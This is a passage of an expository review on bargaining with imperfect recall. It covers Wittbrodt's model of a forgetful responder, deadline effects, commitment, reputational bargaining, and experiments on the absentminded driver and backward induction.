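This rises from 0 at δ = 1/2 to 3/5 at δ = 1, so more patient players fail to agree more often. A patient responder loses little by waiting, so he would reject every greedy offer unless the reward for waiting were smaller. The proposer's last offer therefore has to be greedy more often to keep the responder willing to accept, and he rejects a third of those offers too.

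The 2025 version also contradicts its own probabilities for each round when it states that, among talks that end in a deal, more patient players take longer to reach it. Those probabilities imply that more patient players reach a deal slightly sooner on average, because patience reduces the number of deals in the last round without changing the number in earlier rounds. With two rounds, the average time to a deal falls from about 1.32 rounds at δ = 0.6 to 1.29 at δ = 1. The paper's formula for the average treats the last round like the others, so it leaves out the extra deals that fair offers produce in that round.

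### Committing to a rule in advance

Wittbrodt also considers a responder who chooses r before the talks begin and cannot reconsider, and finds that the possible outcomes are the same. An organisation might commit to r by giving the same mandate to every lawyer who may have to negotiate for it.

At the start, the responder's problem resembles the driver's. Accepting an offer is like taking an exit, and he wants to choose one exit probability for the whole road. But his last exit varies. With probability s, it pays 1/4 and looks like the earlier ones. Otherwise, it pays 1/2 and, in Wittbrodt's comparison, has a sign marking it as the last.

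In the two-round example, with s = 3/5, a rule of accepting greedy offers with probability r is worth

r/4 + (1 − r)[(3/5)(r/4) + (2/5)(1/2)] = 1/5 + r/5 − 3r²/20

in advance. The slope is 1/5 − 3r/10, which is zero at r = 2/3. That is also the r that leaves him indifferent when he has an offer in front of him. At the peak, the rule is worth 4/15. Accepting every greedy offer would be worth 1/4, and rejecting every one would be worth 1/5.

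As in the driver problem, a planning-optimal rule is always action-optimal, which Aumann and colleagues call "a general phenomenon". The converse holds in this bargaining game but not in general. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that strategies form a multiselves equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy meets the first-order conditions of the advance-planning problem. These conditions depend only on the slope of the payoff, so a rule can meet them and still be the worst plan, as it is for the driver fleeing the policeman. The converse holds for the forgetful responder because his payoff curve has a single peak and no other flat point.

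The match also holds in the other two outcomes. If every offer is greedy, a responder who commits in advance should accept at once. If every offer is fair, a mandate to reject greedy offers does not lower his payoff, because it is never used.

The match holds only if the proposer doesn't see the mandate before she decides what to offer. If the responder could publish it, he would promise to reject every greedy offer. She would then have to make a fair one, which would give him 1/2. The greedy and mixed outcomes remain possible because he has to take her behaviour as given when he chooses his rule, just as he does during the talks.

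### Counting payoffs from round one

If delay reduces payoffs, the match also depends on how the responder values a deal at each point. Wittbrodt measures every payoff from the start of the talks, so accepting a greedy offer is worth 1/4 in round one and δ/4 in round two, even to a responder who is already in round two. This follows from Lambert and colleagues' framework, which attaches payoffs to complete histories of the game rather than to the time that remains.

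The responder might instead discount payoffs from the present, so that a greedy offer is worth 1/4 whenever he receives it and only further delay reduces its value. If he knew the round, this change would make no difference, because it would multiply the value of every option by the same amount. But if he is unsure, he adds up his gains and losses across both rounds, and discounting from the present gives round two more weight.

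With δ = 0.9, he is willing to mix when the last offer is greedy with probability 8/15 (about 0.533) if he counts from round one, or 12/23 (about 0.522) if he counts from the present. If the proposer made greedy last offers with the second probability, someone writing a mandate in advance would accept only about 65% of greedy offers, instead of two-thirds. The proposer would then no longer be willing to make a greedy offer in the last round, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

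Discounting from round one is natural for an organisation that judges the negotiation as a whole. It is less natural for a forgetful individual, who has no obvious reason to value money less because he has already waited for it. The discrepancy is small for patient players and disappears when δ = 1.

### Do deals come just before the deadline?

Wittbrodt offers the mixed outcome as an explanation for settlements on the courthouse steps. In his 2025 version, he writes that "deals are made most frequently immediately prior to the deadline". Economists call this pattern a deadline effect (Fanning 2016, *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*).

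The claim is false for the payoffs in the main example. Out of 1,500 two-round negotiations, 1,000 end in a deal in round one and 400 in round two. Adding rounds makes the difference larger, and no discount factor reverses it.

The rate of agreement among talks that are still open does rise towards the deadline. In round one, 1,000 of 1,500 talks succeed, a rate of 2/3. In round two, 400 of the remaining 500 succeed, a rate of 4/5. With more rounds, the rate stays at 2/3 until the last round and then jumps to somewhat more than 3/4. A lawyer who looked only at cases that had reached the last day would see an unusual number of settlements, even though most settlements happen at the beginning.

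The claim can hold for the totals if the responder accepts few greedy offers. The ratio r, the proposer's payoff from a fair offer divided by her payoff from a greedy one, is small when the responder's preferred deal is much worse for the proposer than her own. At most 1 − r of all talks get past round one, so r must be below 1/2 for the last round to have the most deals.

Suppose each side's preferred deal gives it 4/5 of the pie and the other side 1/5. (The deal that favours the responder is then no longer fair in the ordinary sense.) With δ = 1, r falls to 1/4, and the outcomes are as follows.

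| Number of rounds | Deal in round one | Deal in round two | Deal in round three | Deal in round four | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% | – | – | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 18.8% | 25.6% | – | 30.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% |

With two rounds, bargainers reach more deals at the deadline than before it. With three, the last round has only slightly more deals than the first, and with four it has fewer than the first but still more than the third. The deadline effect in this example also comes with many failed negotiations. Between 23.7% and 37.5% end without a deal, compared with at most one in fifteen in the main example.

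Fanning explains deadline effects by reputation instead of forgetting. In his model, some bargainers will not move from their demands. Rational bargainers imitate them, hoping the other side will give in first, and risk running out of time without a deal because nobody is sure when the deadline will arrive. According to Wittbrodt, deals in this model are most common at the start and just before the deadline. The forgetful bargainer in the four-round example produces the same U-shape, so the timing of deals alone would not show which explanation was right. An investigator would also need to know whether the bargainers had lost track of the earlier rounds or were only pretending to be stubborn.

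## How far does the bargaining result depend on the details of the model?

In the main example, the responder can hold out because only two offers are possible, he is the one who forgets, and waiting reduces payoffs only slightly. Wittbrodt varies these features separately. Immediate agreement remains possible after every change, but the changes often rule out delay.

### Patience

With two rounds, delay can occur only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Below that, even a certain fair offer in the next round is worth less to the responder than a greedy offer now. He therefore accepts every greedy offer, so the proposer makes only greedy offers.

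Longer negotiations require more patience. Wittbrodt puts the threshold at about 0.886 for three rounds and 0.971 for four.

These figures are higher than delay requires. Suppose there are three rounds and the last offer is always fair, which makes waiting as attractive as possible. The responder accepts two-thirds of greedy offers, so on average he receives a third as many in round two as in round one. Accepting is worth 1/4 in round one and δ/4 in round two, for a weighted total of 1/4 + δ/12. If he rejects in round one, he either accepts a greedy offer in round two or gets the fair one in round three, which gives him an expected δ/6 + δ²/6. Rejecting in round two is worth δ²/2, with a weight of one-third. The total for rejecting is therefore δ/6 + δ²/3, which equals the total for accepting when δ = 3/4. Above that value, the proposer can keep him indifferent by making her last offer greedy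 some of the time, so an equilibrium with delay exists.

| Number of rounds | Lowest δ at which the responder will sometimes reject and sometimes accept | Wittbrodt's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0.971 |

The difference arises because Wittbrodt derives the thresholds from the problem of a responder who commits to a rule in advance, and requires that accepting two-thirds of greedy offers be a peak of that responder's payoff. With three rounds and δ = 0.8, this rule is at a trough. Judged in advance, it is worth 0.242, compared with 0.25 for accepting every greedy offer and 0.26 for rejecting every one. It is still action-optimal, as some drivers' worst rules are. The rule becomes a local peak at δ = 0.886, but it is not the best plan until δ reaches about 0.944. With more than two rounds, moderately patient bargainers can therefore reach an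 equilibrium with delay that no responder committing to a rule in advance would choose.

### A pie that can be cut anywhere

Now suppose the proposer can offer any share of the pie. There are two rounds, δ is 0.9, and her second offer does not depend on what the responder has rejected. If she plans to offer half in round two, waiting is worth at most 0.45 to him. He would therefore accept 0.46 in either round, so she has no reason to offer half. But if she plans to offer 0.46, he would accept 0.42.

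She can undercut any positive offer in this way. Choosing her second offer at random doesn't help, because she never needs to offer more than 0.9 times the average of her possible second offers. Those offers can't all be at most 0.9 times their average unless they are all zero. She therefore offers nothing, and he accepts at once, as he would with a perfect memory. She could not undercut this way in the main example, because no offer between 1/4 and 1/2 was available.

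If delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, undercutting fails because the responder rejects any offer below what he expects to get in round two. The parties can then agree on any split, but they still agree immediately.

Delay occurs again if waiting costs nothing and the proposer's second offer also depends on her first. She opens with 1/4, and if the responder rejects it, she offers 1/4 or 1/2 at random, as in the main example. If she opens with any other share below half, she then offers 1/2 for certain. When the responder sees an unfamiliar low offer, he assumes he is in round one and rejects the offer, because he expects half in the next round. The proposer is willing to follow this plan because offering 1/4 and 1/2 are worth the same to her in round two.

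Wittbrodt proves that with a fully divisible pie, delay is possible only if δ is exactly 1, which is a severe restriction because bargainers nearly always lose something by waiting. The construction also predicts very little, because it works for any pair of low and high offers. If the offers are 1/10 and 9/10, the responder accepts the low one only one time in nine, and about 65% of negotiations fail.

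The revised paper gives some support for studying two offers, however. It considers equilibria with delay in which the responder sometimes accepts each opening offer and the proposer's later behaviour does not depend on which of her planned opening offers she made. In all of these, she has a single opening offer, and in round two she either repeats it or makes one particular, more generous offer.

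### Gaps between the possible offers

In the 2025 version, Wittbrodt finds that if the proposer's offers do not depend on past rejections, delay can survive discounting only if the set of possible offers is "δ-punctured". This means that the set contains some positive share *a* for the responder with a gap directly above or below it. A gap above must run at least from *a* to *a*/δ, and a gap below at least from δ*a* to *a*, with more possible offers on the other side of the gap. The proposer then cannot replace a generous offer with a slightly lower one that the responder would still accept. In the main example, no possible offer lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so the gap is wide enough if δ is at least 1/2.

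When offers are evenly spaced, as they are when money comes in whole cents, this condition holds whenever δ is above 1/2, because two cents is twice as much as one. But a small gap between offers causes little delay. The chance that the responder rejects the opening offer is the gap divided by the share the proposer would keep under the lower offer. In the main example, this is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or one in three. If the parties are dividing a dollar, are very patient, and the proposer chooses between offering 25 and 26 cents, it is one in 75. Delay is common only if the gap is large compared with what the proposer keeps, as it may be when the pie consists of a few indivisible assets.

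### When the proposer forgets

In another variant with two rounds and the original two offers, the responder remembers everything and the proposer cannot tell the rounds apart. The responder knows when he is in the last round and accepts whatever she offers in that round, so they always reach an agreement.

The proposer makes a greedy offer with the same probability, g, in both rounds. In round one, the responder is willing to either accept or reject it if

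δ[g/4 + (1 − g)/2] = 1/4,

which gives g = 2 − 1/δ. If δ is 0.6, the proposer is greedy one time in three. The responder accepts about 21% of greedy first offers, and about 26% of negotiations go to a second round.

This delay disappears when the players are very patient. A patient responder loses little by waiting, so the proposer has to be greedy more often to keep him indifferent. But a patient proposer also loses less from a rejection, and if it is already round two, a greedy offer is sure to succeed. Once δ exceeds about 0.64, she would rather make a greedy offer even if the responder were certain to reject it in round one. The players then agree immediately, on either greedy or fair terms.

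Just below this limit, the chance of delay is 2 − 1/0.64, or about 0.44. The 2025 version gives 0.764, which does not follow from its formula. The limit also depends on how the proposer values a deal in round two. Wittbrodt counts the proposer's payoffs from the present here. If the proposer counted from round one, as the responder does in the main model, the limit would be 2/3.

When both players forget, delay is again possible for any δ above 1/2, and talks can fail because the responder may reject the last offer without knowing it is the last. When delay doesn't reduce payoffs, the equations imply that the proposer makes a greedy offer 46% of the time and the responder accepts 41% of those offers.

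| Who forgets (two rounds) | Values of δ that allow delay | Chance of delay | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder | Above 1/2 | 0.33 | Up to 0.07 |
| Proposer | Between 1/2 and about 0.64 | Up to 0.44 | 0 |
| Both | Above 1/2 | 0.27 if δ = 1 | 0.07 if δ = 1 |

The responder does much better when the proposer forgets too. In the mixed outcome, the responder's average share of the pie rises from 0.27 to 0.40, while the proposer's falls from 0.67 to 0.52. A proposer who knows which round it is can save her fair offers for the end, but one who doesn't know has to make them just as often in round one.

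### Forgetting as a mandate

In a theory of legal disputes, the forgetful responder could be interpreted as a committee with a fixed mandate. Its negotiators may all know the date, but they cannot use it under the mandate. This interpretation avoids assuming that a party to the dispute does not know the date, which may seem odd.

On this reading, the committee's advantage comes from commitment. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, credit Thomas Schelling with first explaining how a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. A bargainer who can bind himself to reject poor offers may force the other side to make better ones.

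The committee would like to add an exception for the last round. In the mixed outcome with two rounds and no discounting, the mandate to accept two-thirds of greedy offers is worth 4/15, or about 0.27. A mandate to reject greedy offers in round one and accept anything in round two would be worth 0.35, because the proposer's last offer is fair 40% of the time. But if she expected this exception, her last offer would always be greedy, and the committee would be back to 1/4. The fixed mandate therefore helps only if she believes it has no such exception. A forgetful bargainer could not apply the exception, but a committee could, so something else must prevent it, such as a rule that only a full meeting can change the mandate.

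Under either reading, the greedy outcome, in which the parties agree immediately, is still an equilibrium. Knowing that one party has lost track of the rounds is therefore not enough to predict delay.

A responder who remembers every offer but was never told the deadline may know that this is the third offer, but not whether there will be a fourth. He can therefore treat a third offer differently from a first, and he can revise his beliefs about the deadline as the talks continue. Wittbrodt suspects that delay is possible in this case too, but has not worked it out. One complication is that the proposer's offers could reveal something about the time remaining, which might allow many different equilibria.

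### Delay from stubbornness

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, developed the reputational explanation of delay that Fanning later applied to deadlines. In their model, which has no deadline, ordinary bargainers imitate obstinate ones, so the talks become a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to concede.

Suppose each side demands three-quarters of the pie and a month's delay reduces a deal's value by a tenth. A bargainer who waits a month instead of conceding loses about a tenth of the quarter she could have had, or 1/40 of the pie. If the other side concedes, she gains an extra 1/2. She is indifferent between waiting and conceding if he concedes with a probability of about 1/20 each month. If one bargainer in ten is obstinate, the standoff can last about 46 months, by which time anyone still holding out must be obstinate.

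This delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become rarer, provided that ordinary bargainers can choose among many demands. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain that a smaller demand strengthens a bargainer's position in the war of attrition, so ordinary bargainers have a reason to demand less. In Wittbrodt's main example, the one-in-three chance of delay does not shrink as the players become more patient. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the responder in that example is certain to be forgetful, and a responder who only occasionally forgets would be a closer comparison.

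Another advantage of Abreu and Gul's predictions is that once the two sides have made their initial demands, the outcome does not depend on the order or timing of later offers, as long as both can make offers frequently. In Wittbrodt's model, the outcome depends a good deal on who makes the offers and which offers are possible. But the reputational explanation does depend on how obstinacy arises. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Shinsuke Kambe in which bargainers start out flexible but may become committed to a demand after making it. The bargainers choose demands that are just compatible and agree immediately, even if commitment is likely.

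Fanning (2016), in *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"*, extends the reputational account of deadline effects from uncertain deadlines to known ones, provided that an agreed deal takes an unpredictable time to carry out. For example, two football clubs may agree on a player before midnight on the last day of a transfer window and still fail to finish the paperwork in time, even though both know what time it is. A reliable reminder of the round could therefore help tell the explanations apart, because it would remove the delay in Wittbrodt's model but would not stop a bargainer from pretending to be stubborn.

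### Costly attention and uncertainty about the other side

A bargainer may also miss information because it takes effort to acquire. In Ravid (2018), *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, a seller who knows the quality of a product makes repeated offers to a buyer who must attend to both the product and the offers. Deals take longer when quality is lower. The buyer gets a significant share of the gains, even when offers are frequent and attention takes almost no effort. As with forgetting, a limitation makes the buyer harder to exploit. Telling the buyer the product's quality would reduce both the buyer's gains and the total gains from trade. Unlike Wittbrodt's responder, who cannot learn the round with any amount of effort, this buyer chooses how much to notice.

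The published version, *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020), allows only a single offer, so it can explain why a deal fails but not why one is delayed. In the equilibria that Ravid considers robust, there is no trade if attention takes a lot of effort. If it takes little effort, there is trade, but the buyer overpays for poor products and underpays for good ones.

In Friedenberg (2019), *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, the bargainers know each other's payoffs and possible moves, and can be unsure what the other will do only after a surprise. Friedenberg shows that this uncertainty is enough for delay, even if each assumes that the other is rational for as long as the other's behaviour allows. Beliefs about surprises also support the fair outcome in Wittbrodt's model, where the responder would reject a greedy offer that he never expects to see. Unlike Friedenberg's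 bargainers, he has to work out when the surprise happened as well as what will follow it.

An older explanation for disputes that settle just before trial is private information. In Kathryn Spier's 1992 model of pretrial bargaining, one side knows more than the other about what the case is worth. The less informed side makes offers that some opponents accept and others reject, depending on what they know, and many cases settle at the last moment. This explanation requires no lapse of memory, but it does require unequal information about the case. In Wittbrodt's model, both sides know exactly what a deal is worth.

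### When a short memory removes delay

Limited memory can also have the opposite effect. *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining* (Okbay, 2012) studies three or more people who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no deadline. Everyone must agree. Avner Shaked showed that if they have unlimited memories and are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium. For example, one person may accept a tiny share because the others would punish her for refusing and reward anyone who helped punish her.

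Okbay restricts each player to strategies that depend only on the current and previous rounds. Such strategies cannot support these elaborate punishments, and only one equilibrium remains. In it, the players agree immediately and, if they are patient, divide the pie almost equally. A player may deviate to a strategy with a longer memory, but she gains nothing by it.

The two results differ because players use memory differently in the two games. Okbay's players have no deadline, so they use a long memory mainly to decide whom to punish or reward. Wittbrodt's responder needs his memory to know when the last round has come. With a divisible pie, both uses of memory matter for delay in Wittbrodt's model. The responder must have forgotten the round, and the proposer must remember her first offer so that, if it was unplanned, she can offer half the pie next.

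## How do people behave in experiments?

An experiment can test whether people who have lost track of where they are depart from their own plans, though it cannot settle what a rational driver should do. Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning suggests that such people would exit more often than they had planned. For the bargaining model, the relevant question is whether people who know which round they are in reason backwards from the deadline.

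### Two people in place of one driver

Huck and Müller argue that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither make subjects absentminded nor control for absentmindedness. According to Deck and Sarangi, Huck and Müller thought that drugs might work, but instead tested Gilboa's version of the problem, with two subjects who shared the payoffs and could randomise.

When subjects repeatedly got new partners at random, their choices came close to the equilibrium in which both agents follow the driver's best plan, which is to exit with probability 1/3 under the original payoffs. When the same two people kept playing together, one ended up exiting and the other continuing, which a single driver cannot do.

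The experiment with changing partners tests only Gilboa's version of the problem, so its apparent support for the best plan is limited to that version. The disputed assumption is that a change of mind now would also govern the choice at the next intersection, and a subject paired with a stranger has no reason to believe that. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) point out in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* that Huck and Müller also did not ask their subjects for a plan, so nobody can tell whether the subjects departed from one.

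Deck and Sarangi add that having a partner gives a subject new motives. If she exits, she is gambling with someone else's money as well as her own, and she may like to give her partner a chance to decide. If so, she would exit less often than she would alone.

### Making one person forget

Deck and Sarangi had the same person choose at both exits and overloaded that person's memory. They approached students in busy places at the University of Arkansas, such as the student union, and 54 took part on handheld computers. In each of 30 periods, a student had five seconds to choose "exit" or "stay" on a road map and to match a letter for ten cents. Each map appeared twice, with other maps in between. The first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. The maps paid between $1 and $5, and one randomly drawn period counted for money. Afterwards, the students tried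 to tell maps they had seen from new ones. They got an average of 7.5 out of 14 right, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

One map paid $1, $5 and $2, which is the driver's problem with a dollar added to every payoff. About 65% of the students exited on each of the two viewings, which is closer to 5/9 than to 1/3. But the students had no randomising device, so this figure describes the group's choices rather than a rule that any student followed. About 73% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 55% or so expected if each student had exited at random 65% of the time. Many students therefore seem to have favoured one answer.

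Students' choices on two other maps make it doubtful that these five-second decisions reflect any theory. One map paid $1, $4 and $3, and the other paid a dollar more at each destination. On both, the driver should always continue, whether he reasons like Piccione and Rubinstein or like Aumann, Hart and Perry. Yet 36% of the students took the first exit on one map and 64% did on the other, which Deck and Sarangi found perplexing.

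They also asked students for their plans at the end of the session. On the driver's map, 54% of the students planned to stay on the road but had taken the first exit. Levati and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair, because a plan was a single fixed instruction for both exits, while a student on the road could choose differently at each viewing. The best plan without randomizing is always to continue, and the best plan with randomizing is to exit some of the time, so a student's plan and choices could differ without being inconsistent.

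### An urn and no time limit

Levati and colleagues therefore let people randomise at both stages. Their subjects, 144 students in Jena, filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. The students first made plans for 56 maps, filling one urn per map that applied to both intersections. Then they drove through the same maps, each twice in a run of 144 decisions, and filled a new urn each time. They had no time limit and earned €35.40 on average for about two hours.

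For half the subjects, the first urn always governed the first intersection. This gave them a clue to their location, because a map shown early in the session was probably new. For the other half, the computer decided at random which urn governed which intersection, so even with perfect memory they could not have worked out their location. Within each half, some subjects also had to guess their location and bet on the guess.

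In this experiment, as in Deck and Sarangi's, a driver who exits at the first intersection still sees the map again, though his second choice no longer matters. Every driver therefore sees the map twice, and should think he is equally likely to be at his first or second viewing, whatever his probability of exiting. For the driver's payoffs, exiting with probability 1/3 is still the only action-optimal rule, and exiting with probability 5/9 is still the only rule that passes Piccione and Rubinstein's test.

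One map had the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. The table gives the average probability of exiting that subjects chose for it.

| What matched urns to intersections | Did subjects guess their location? | Exit probability when planning | Exit probability on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of viewing | Yes | 22% | 56% |
| Order of viewing | No | 23% | 47% |
| Chance | Yes | 26% | 31% |
| Chance | No | 20% | 24% |

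The 56% in the top row is poor evidence for Piccione and Rubinstein's rule, even though it is almost exactly 5/9, because the subjects in the top two rows had some idea of where they were. They exited more often as the session went on. A subject who always knew where she was would continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, so she would continue 50% of the time.

The bottom two rows are a cleaner test, and the choices there are closer to 1/3. These subjects also exited more often than they had planned, although the difference is statistically clear only for those who guessed their location. But they had planned to exit too rarely, so changing their minds moved them closer to the best plan.

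The same shift appeared on all ten maps whose highest payoff was at the second exit. In all four groups, subjects exited more often on the road than they had planned, on average, and the difference was significant at the 10% level in 37 of the 40 comparisons. The probability of continuing fell on average to 69% of its planned value where the order of viewing gave a clue, and to 85% where the matching was random.

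Piccione and Rubinstein's test gives a prediction to compare with these figures. If the best plan is to continue with probability p* and the driver's current rule is to continue with probability q, his best new rule is to continue with probability p* − q/2. He would keep his current rule only if q were two-thirds of p*, which is 4/9 when p* is 2/3. People who planned well and then followed this time-consistent rule would therefore continue 67% as often as planned. The groups with a clue come very close to this, but the groups without one show only about half the predicted drop.

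However, the subjects' plans were often far from optimal. On the map where the best plan was to continue with probability 25%, the four groups planned on 37% to 45% and then chose 28% to 31% on the road. Deck and Sarangi could have missed such a difference between plans and choices, because they mainly compared choices on the road with the theoretical optimum.

The design has its own weakness because all subjects planned before they drove. Even in the two groups where the urns were matched at random and the time of day gave no information, subjects continued less often as the session went on. According to the regressions, the rate of continuing fell over 144 decisions by about 4 percentage points in one group and 13 in the other. Similar drift may account for part of the gap between plans and actions. Having half the subjects drive first would have shown how much.

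### Acting on a guess

Levati and colleagues suspect that people behave as if they knew which intersection they were at. Their best evidence comes from a map that paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end. The driver should always exit, and neither side of the theoretical dispute gives him a reason to change that plan. Subjects gave continuing a probability of 2% when planning but 23% on the road. Continuing is the better choice only for someone who knows he is at the second intersection, where it brings 30 instead of 10. Because people exited less often than they had planned, a general taste for exiting cannot explain the change.

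The subjects who guessed their location behaved in the same way. When urns were matched to intersections at random, a guess was no better than chance. Yet on the driver's map, subjects continued with 75% probability when they guessed they were at the first intersection and 59% when they guessed the second.

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver assigns a probability to each location and takes both into account, but these subjects seem to have judged one location more likely and acted as if they were there. So people depart from their plans, but probably not through the reasoning that makes the driver's case a paradox. That reasoning also assumes that a new rule will still apply at the next intersection, while in both experiments each choice made on the road applied to only one intersection.

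### Do bargainers reason backwards?

Forgetting can disrupt backward induction in a negotiation only if the bargainers would otherwise use it. Camerer and Johnson (1993), in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, studied whether people do so in a three-round game in which two players take turns making offers. The players divide $5.00 if they agree in round one, $2.50 in round two and $1.25 in round three.

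In round three, the first player makes the offer and can keep the whole $1.25. The second player must therefore offer her $1.25 in round two, which leaves $1.25 for him. So in round one she only needs to offer him $1.25, and she keeps $3.75.

People offer much more than backward induction predicts. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) found an average offer of $2.11 in a game with the same predicted offer. The players might care about fairness, expect the other side to reject a low offer, or not think as far ahead as round three.

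Robot opponents help to separate these explanations. A subject who knows that the robot will play the theoretical strategy has no reason to be fair or to fear a spiteful rejection, so she should offer $1.25 if she can reason backwards. In the working-paper version of the study, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) report that subjects offered robots $1.84, and $1.22 after instruction in backward induction. Offers to people had exceeded the prediction by 86 cents. Playing against a robot removed 27 cents of that excess, and instruction removed the rest. By this measure, fairness and the fear of rejection account for about a third of the excess, and limited calculation for two-thirds.

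Johnson and colleagues also used a computer to hide the amount at stake in each round until the subject looked it up, and to record the order and length of her look-ups. Someone reasoning backwards has to start with the last amount, whereas someone who looks only a little way ahead can ignore it. Even a subject who cares about fairness needs the last amount to reason backwards, because she still has to know what her opponent could get by refusing. Without instruction, subjects did not look at the amounts in the order, or for the length of time, that backward induction requires.

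The look-ups would not be enough by themselves, because a subject who has decided to split the money roughly in half doesn't need the later amounts either. But she would have little reason to be generous to a robot. Some economists reject look-up evidence altogether. Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, describes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's view that economic theory is meant to explain only decisions, so only decisions should count in testing it. But the offers to robots are decisions, and they support the same conclusion.

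Subjects trained in backward induction did not fully apply it when they bargained with untrained subjects. Offers in these pairings settled about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

### Longer games and fairer offers

An older experiment by Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel shows limited lookahead without any tracking. *Backward induction or forward reasoning?* (Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser, 2012) lists its results. Backward induction predicts an opening offer of 25% of the first pie in games of two, three and five rounds. Actual offers were about 25% to 30% in the two-round game, 50% in the three-round game and 34% in the five-round game. The second-round pies were 25%, 50% and 34% of the first, respectively, so the players seem to have treated every game as if it ended after round two.

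Berninghaus and colleagues ran their own experiment with 248 subjects, who played games of up to two, three, four and five rounds, in that order. The first pie was 100 points, worth €5. Later pies were smaller, and after each rejection the game might end at random. Before a game began, players could pay to learn the size of any later pie or the probability of reaching it, at one point for each piece of information.

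| Maximum number of rounds | Opening offer predicted by backward induction | Median opening offer | Opening offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 41 | 78% |
| 3 | 24 | 45 | 79% |
| 4 | 24 | 43 | 78% |
| 5 | 25.5 | 45 | 83% |

About a third of the players bought no information, and those who made the opening offer typically proposed an equal or nearly equal split. In the two-round game, 26 of the 124 proposers bought both facts they needed to reason backwards, and those 26 offered 38.8 on average, near the predicted 36. In the five-round game, only one proposer bought all the information that backward induction requires.

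Berninghaus and colleagues conclude that people reason backwards in short games and switch to looking ahead, or to equal splits, in longer ones. The two-round game doesn't really show that people reason backwards, because backward induction there only involves looking one round ahead. All the subjects also played the shortest game first, so experience may have changed their approach as much as the length of the game did.

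Their results suggest a larger role for fairness than the offers to robots do. Responders rejected about half of the opening offers between 35 and 40 points, and Berninghaus and colleagues calculate that offering less than 45 was unprofitable. Even a proposer who could reason backwards perfectly would therefore have made a fairly generous offer if she understood her opponents.

People still fail at backward induction when large sums are at stake. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) documents such failures in more than 40 years of data from the American game show *The Price Is Right*, where contestants play a sequential game that backward induction can solve.

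### What this means for a forgetful bargainer

The bargainers in these experiments always knew which round they were in, so their behaviour does not test Wittbrodt's account of a responder who has lost count. It does cast doubt on his benchmark, in which a responder with perfect recall accepts a quarter of the pie at once. In the games that Berninghaus and colleagues ran, responders accepted two of the 14 opening offers of at least 20 but less than 30 points out of 100. Roughly a fifth of all opening offers failed. Delay in a real negotiation is therefore weak evidence that somebody has lost track of the rounds.

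One part of the model has some indirect experimental support. For the fair outcome to hold, the responder must treat an unexpected greedy offer as a slip and still expect a fair offer next. In an experiment on sequential games, Goncalves, Kneeland and Ziegler found that a surprising move strongly predicted further departures from the expected play, but participants inferred too little from it. Those who had thought such a move unlikely continued to rule out later ones. A responder like them would hold the belief required for the fair outcome, but he might well be wrong about a real proposer.

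A direct test would have to hide the round from some responders and show it to others, while keeping the same two possible offers for both groups. People also reject low offers because they seem unfair, so only the difference between the groups' rejection rates could show the effect of forgetting. The experimenters would have to tell proposers which kind of responder they faced, because the forgetful responder's advantage comes from what the proposer expects him to do.
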